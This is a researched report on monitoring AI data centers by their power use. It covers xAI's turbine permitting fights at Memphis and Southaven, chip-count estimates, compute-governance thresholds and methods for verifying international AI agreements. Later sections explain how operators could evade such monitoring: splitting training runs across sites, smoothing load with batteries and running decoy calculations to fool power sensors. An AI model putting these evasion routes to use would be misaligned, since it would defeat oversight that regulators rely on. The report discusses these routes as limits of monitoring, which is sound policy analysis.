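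Satellite images helped outsiders check whether companies obeyed Beijing's orders. In 2018 the research group CoalSwarm, now called Global Energy Monitor, found that construction had resumed at coal plants the central government had halted.

American states face a smaller version of the levy problem. Many pay for energy efficiency programs and help for poor households through charges on utility bills, which an off-grid data center never receives. A state that wants the money can charge for each megawatt-hour the data center's generators produce, but it needs a meter there and the right to read it.

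### xAI's turbines at Memphis and Southaven

The Memphis chamber of commerce announced xAI's first site on June 5, 2024, after local officials had negotiated privately with the company for months. Gas turbines began arriving soon afterward, and residents noticed them before any agency had published anything. On August 1 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm, asked the Shelby County Health Department for the site's permits. The department found none, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported that later that month the department was still treating the turbines as temporary machines that needed no permit.

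SELC now represents the NAACP, a civil rights organization, in a lawsuit against xAI, so its account comes from one side. But its counts are based on photographs, and state records later confirmed the pattern at a second site.

#### How outsiders counted the machines

In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines at Memphis. In April SELC photographed the site from an aircraft and counted 35. The mayor said only 15 of them were running, but thermal images from a second flight showed more than 30 hot enough to be in use. After the NAACP gave notice in June that it intended to sue, xAI removed the turbines that its application didn't cover, and in July the county gave it a permit for the other 15. SELC appealed, but the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot in December.

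By then xAI was doing the same thing on a larger scale a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. In July 2025 its subsidiary MZX Tech bought a former power plant there to supply Colossus 2, a second data center in Memphis. Eighteen turbines arrived in August, but the public first learned of them in November, when neighbors complained about the noise.

| Date | Site | Turbines | How anyone knew |
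|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Memphis | 35 on site, more than 30 running | Aerial and thermal photographs |
| August 2025 | Southaven | 18 | State records; public complaints from November |
| Late January 2026 | Southaven | 27 on site, 15 running | Thermal drone footage |
| July 2026 | Southaven | 69 | State order |
| End of August 2026 | Southaven | 58, if xAI added none | Company removed 11 |

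The January count comes from *'A different set of rules'*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight. Floodlight also obtained public records showing that xAI had used 18 of the 27 turbines since at least November. The records cover months, whereas the thermal images used for the January count show only the turbines that were hot at that moment.

Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the state's count of 69 turbines was more than double what the company had previously acknowledged, and put the site's capacity at about 1,775 MW. Thomas had counted 1,498 MW at the Memphis and Southaven sites together, using a satellite image from May 13. Some of the turbines came online after he published, so even a careful outside count can be far out of date within two months.

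#### Whether a turbine on a trailer is mobile

U.S. law requires a permit before anyone builds a major source of air pollution. Movable engines, such as those in construction equipment, come under separate rules. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) told xAI in July 2025 that each generator could count as mobile because it would stay attached to a flatbed trailer, DeSoto County News reports. Under that interpretation, each generator could run for up to a year without an air permit.

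Under the federal definition, a stationary turbine is one that doesn't propel itself and isn't meant to move while it works. The NAACP told the court that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). In January 2026 the EPA restated its position that such turbines need permits, and warned that an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all." MDEQ replied that the EPA's rule left the decision to the states.

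xAI does have one good point in its favor, which is that the state regulator had told it in writing that it needed no permit. But the exemption made a large difference to the neighbors. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Earthjustice, in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), put the plant's potential emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The permit application for the 41 permanent turbines that will replace the temporary ones gave about 1,300 tons for all health-harming pollutants together.

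#### What regulators and courts have done

MDEQ approved the 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, three weeks after a public hearing at which nobody spoke in their favor. The NAACP sued in April over the temporary ones and in May asked the court to shut them down.

In June the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that cutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security. A Pentagon official swore that xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work, Gaffney reports. Customers who needed Rusal's aluminum gave the company some protection, and xAI now had a government department as both customer and defender.

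The courts have not accepted the argument so far. On October 19 the federal district court in northern Mississippi ruled that the government may take part in the case but can't end it by itself. On October 30 Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the suit. She found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air rules, according to a CNBC report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). That ruling removes xAI's main defense, but it doesn't decide whether the company broke the law or what it would owe.

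Meanwhile, the state negotiated an order with the company, the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* of July 2026, to retire the temporary turbines in stages. Most must stop by April 2027 and the newest by July 14, 2027, according to News From The States' *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. Some will therefore run past their original one-year limit, which the order attributes to supply delays for the permanent turbines. Environmental groups complained that the order permits another year of illegal pollution, according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental groups call out SpaceXAI and MDEQ over agreed order*. Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*, reported the first removals at the end of August.

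In November the state's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines after a two-day hearing, as Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. Regulators said the company could face $6.1 million in fines for allegedly breaching its water permits, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026).

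The company is still adding buildings. The Mississippi Independent, a local news site, asked the company, eight Southaven officials and MDEQ to confirm a data center planned for the site of a Spam factory, and none of them did. Elon Musk then announced that data center and a second one on social media, and said they would open in November and December (Harress 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

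The state regulator knew about the Southaven turbines before they ran because it had written the exemption letter. Earlier inspections would have helped New Jersey at Vineland but would have changed little here. Mississippi needed a rule requiring public notice of exemptions. A notice in August 2025 would have let the public challenge this one when the site had 18 turbines instead of 69.

### What power reveals about computing

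Anyone who knows how much power a site's computing equipment uses can estimate how many chips it holds. For the first phase of Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, Epoch AI projects 200 MW of equipment and computing power equal to about 253,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a common unit. The figure is easy to reproduce if the site uses Nvidia's GB300 processors, which draw about 2 kilowatts each with their share of the servers and networking and do roughly 2.5 times the work of an H100:

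200 MW ÷ 2 kW = 100,000 processors

100,000 × 2.5 = 250,000 H100-equivalents

How much computing capacity 200 MW can support depends heavily on the chips. An H100 with its share of a server draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 200 MW would run only about 143,000 of them. Epoch AI expects the campus to add another 800 MW by January 2028, with about 1.77 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.45 kilowatts each. If the first 200 MW used chips that efficient, it would run about 440,000 H100-equivalents. Because the same power reading fits a threefold range of computing capacity, an estimate also needs evidence about the chips from purchases, export licenses or company statements.

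The 200 MW is also uncertain. Epoch AI's latest satellite image, now a year old, shows only two partly built buildings. Epoch inferred the December 2026 opening from a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, that was three to six months further along, although the Abu Dhabi buildings were going up faster. The American license that G42 received in November 2025 covered the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, or about 88,000 H100s. Unless the US government has approved more since, the finished buildings could be two-thirds empty.

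Generators are an even rougher guide to computing capacity than computing equipment is. At the Stargate UAE ratio, Southaven's 1,775 MW of turbines in July would correspond to more than 2 million H100-equivalents. If xAI kept the 30% to 70% margin that the IEA considers necessary for reliable on-site gas, and used 14% more power for cooling and other equipment, the plant could power about 900 to 1,200 MW of computing equipment. That cuts the estimate to between 1.2 million and 1.5 million, before accounting for older chips or grid power.

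### Whether large training runs are hard to hide

Researchers who study compute governance, the use of chips and data centers to regulate AI, start from this physical footprint. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large quantities of it are detectable because they need many chips and a lot of power and cooling, suppliers can refuse to provide it, officials can count it, and very few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

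The strength of the argument depends on the size of the training run a government wants to find. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second at the precision normally used for training, and achieves perhaps 40% of that in practice. Over 90 days it would do about 3 × 10²¹ calculations. The table gives the size of site a 90-day run would need, at the Stargate UAE ratio of 0.79 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

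| Calculations in the training run | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (the EU's threshold for its strictest rules on general models) | 3,200 | 2.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ (the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI) | 32,000 | 25 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 250 MW |

Authorities can spot a 250 MW site with its own gas plant from satellite images, gas deliveries and probably noise complaints. A 2.5 MW site could fit inside an office building or an ordinary factory. Power use can therefore reveal the largest runs of leading labs, but not runs near the lower legal thresholds, where regulators have to rely on what developers report. If Epoch AI is right about its size, the first phase of Stargate UAE could pass the EU threshold in a little over a day.

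Critics doubt that the size of a training run is the right thing to monitor. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and changing, because better methods let smaller models do what once required large ones. A company can also train a small model on the output of a large one. Running a stolen or downloaded model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

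A developer can also spread a run over several places. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across multiple data centers, and smaller groups have trained models on computers in several countries. Splitting a 250 MW run across ten sites would make each site harder to notice, but it takes extra engineering and loses some efficiency. The developer would also still buy the same number of chips, so the purchase would appear in records of chip sales. A lab in a hurry has little reason to split a run this way today, but one that wanted to avoid a rule might.

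The strongest reply to the critics is that compute governance doesn't have to identify every dangerous model. If the most capable systems still come first from the largest clusters, watching those clusters gives a government some warning before smaller ones can produce the same abilities. Sastry and his co-authors also acknowledge that close monitoring of computing can invade privacy and concentrate power in whoever does the monitoring.

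### Checking an agreement by energy use

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would need a way to check on each other. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) compares ten methods. Five work without the other country's cooperation: satellite and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. The other five need inspections or special features in the chips. This division fits what happened in Memphis and Southaven, where outsiders could count turbines from the air but needed a regulator's files to learn how long they had run.

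Energy monitoring could in principle show what a site is used for, as well as where it is. Training tends to produce a high load with sharp, regular swings, while the load from answering users' questions follows their waking hours. In 2022, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released labeled records from a computing cluster and showed that software could often use processor data, including power draw, to identify which type of neural network was running.

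That study had readings from each processor, which an outsider doesn't. Batteries also smooth the load before it reaches the generators, so anyone watching the gas supply wouldn't see the swings. Thomas reports that Tesla had sold xAI about $430 million of batteries for Colossus, and that the site had 324 MW of them by May 2025. A useful power sensor would therefore have to be inside the building, between the batteries and the chips. An operator could also mislead an inspector by running useless calculations to make one kind of work look like another.

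Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose monitoring devices attached to the chips as part of a six-layer system that also includes security features built into the chips and protection for whistleblowers. They expect the layers to catch each other's failures, but warn that nobody has built or tested many of the devices.

### Seeing a site and seeing what it trains

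The clearest limit on all of these methods is at Colossus 1, where Anthropic now rents computing from xAI. The public learned from the companies that a competitor's models were now running on the chips. An official could not have learned this from a permit or a satellite image of the turbines.

Authorities need access to a company to find out what it trains, what data it uses and what safety tests it runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report both training runs above 10²⁶ calculations and the location and total computing power of very large clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had made the reporting rules permanent. The department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 dealt with finished models and required no information about electricity.

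In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations, or of learning that it will. It must also keep technical documents that include the model's known or estimated energy use. The Commission could easily compare this information with the yearly energy reports it collects separately from data centers. A developer that declares a training run of 10²⁶ calculations should be able to name a site, its own or a landlord's, that used roughly 25 MW for three months. If the energy reports list a very large AI data center that no declared model accounts for, the Commission has a reason to ask the operator who the tenant is.
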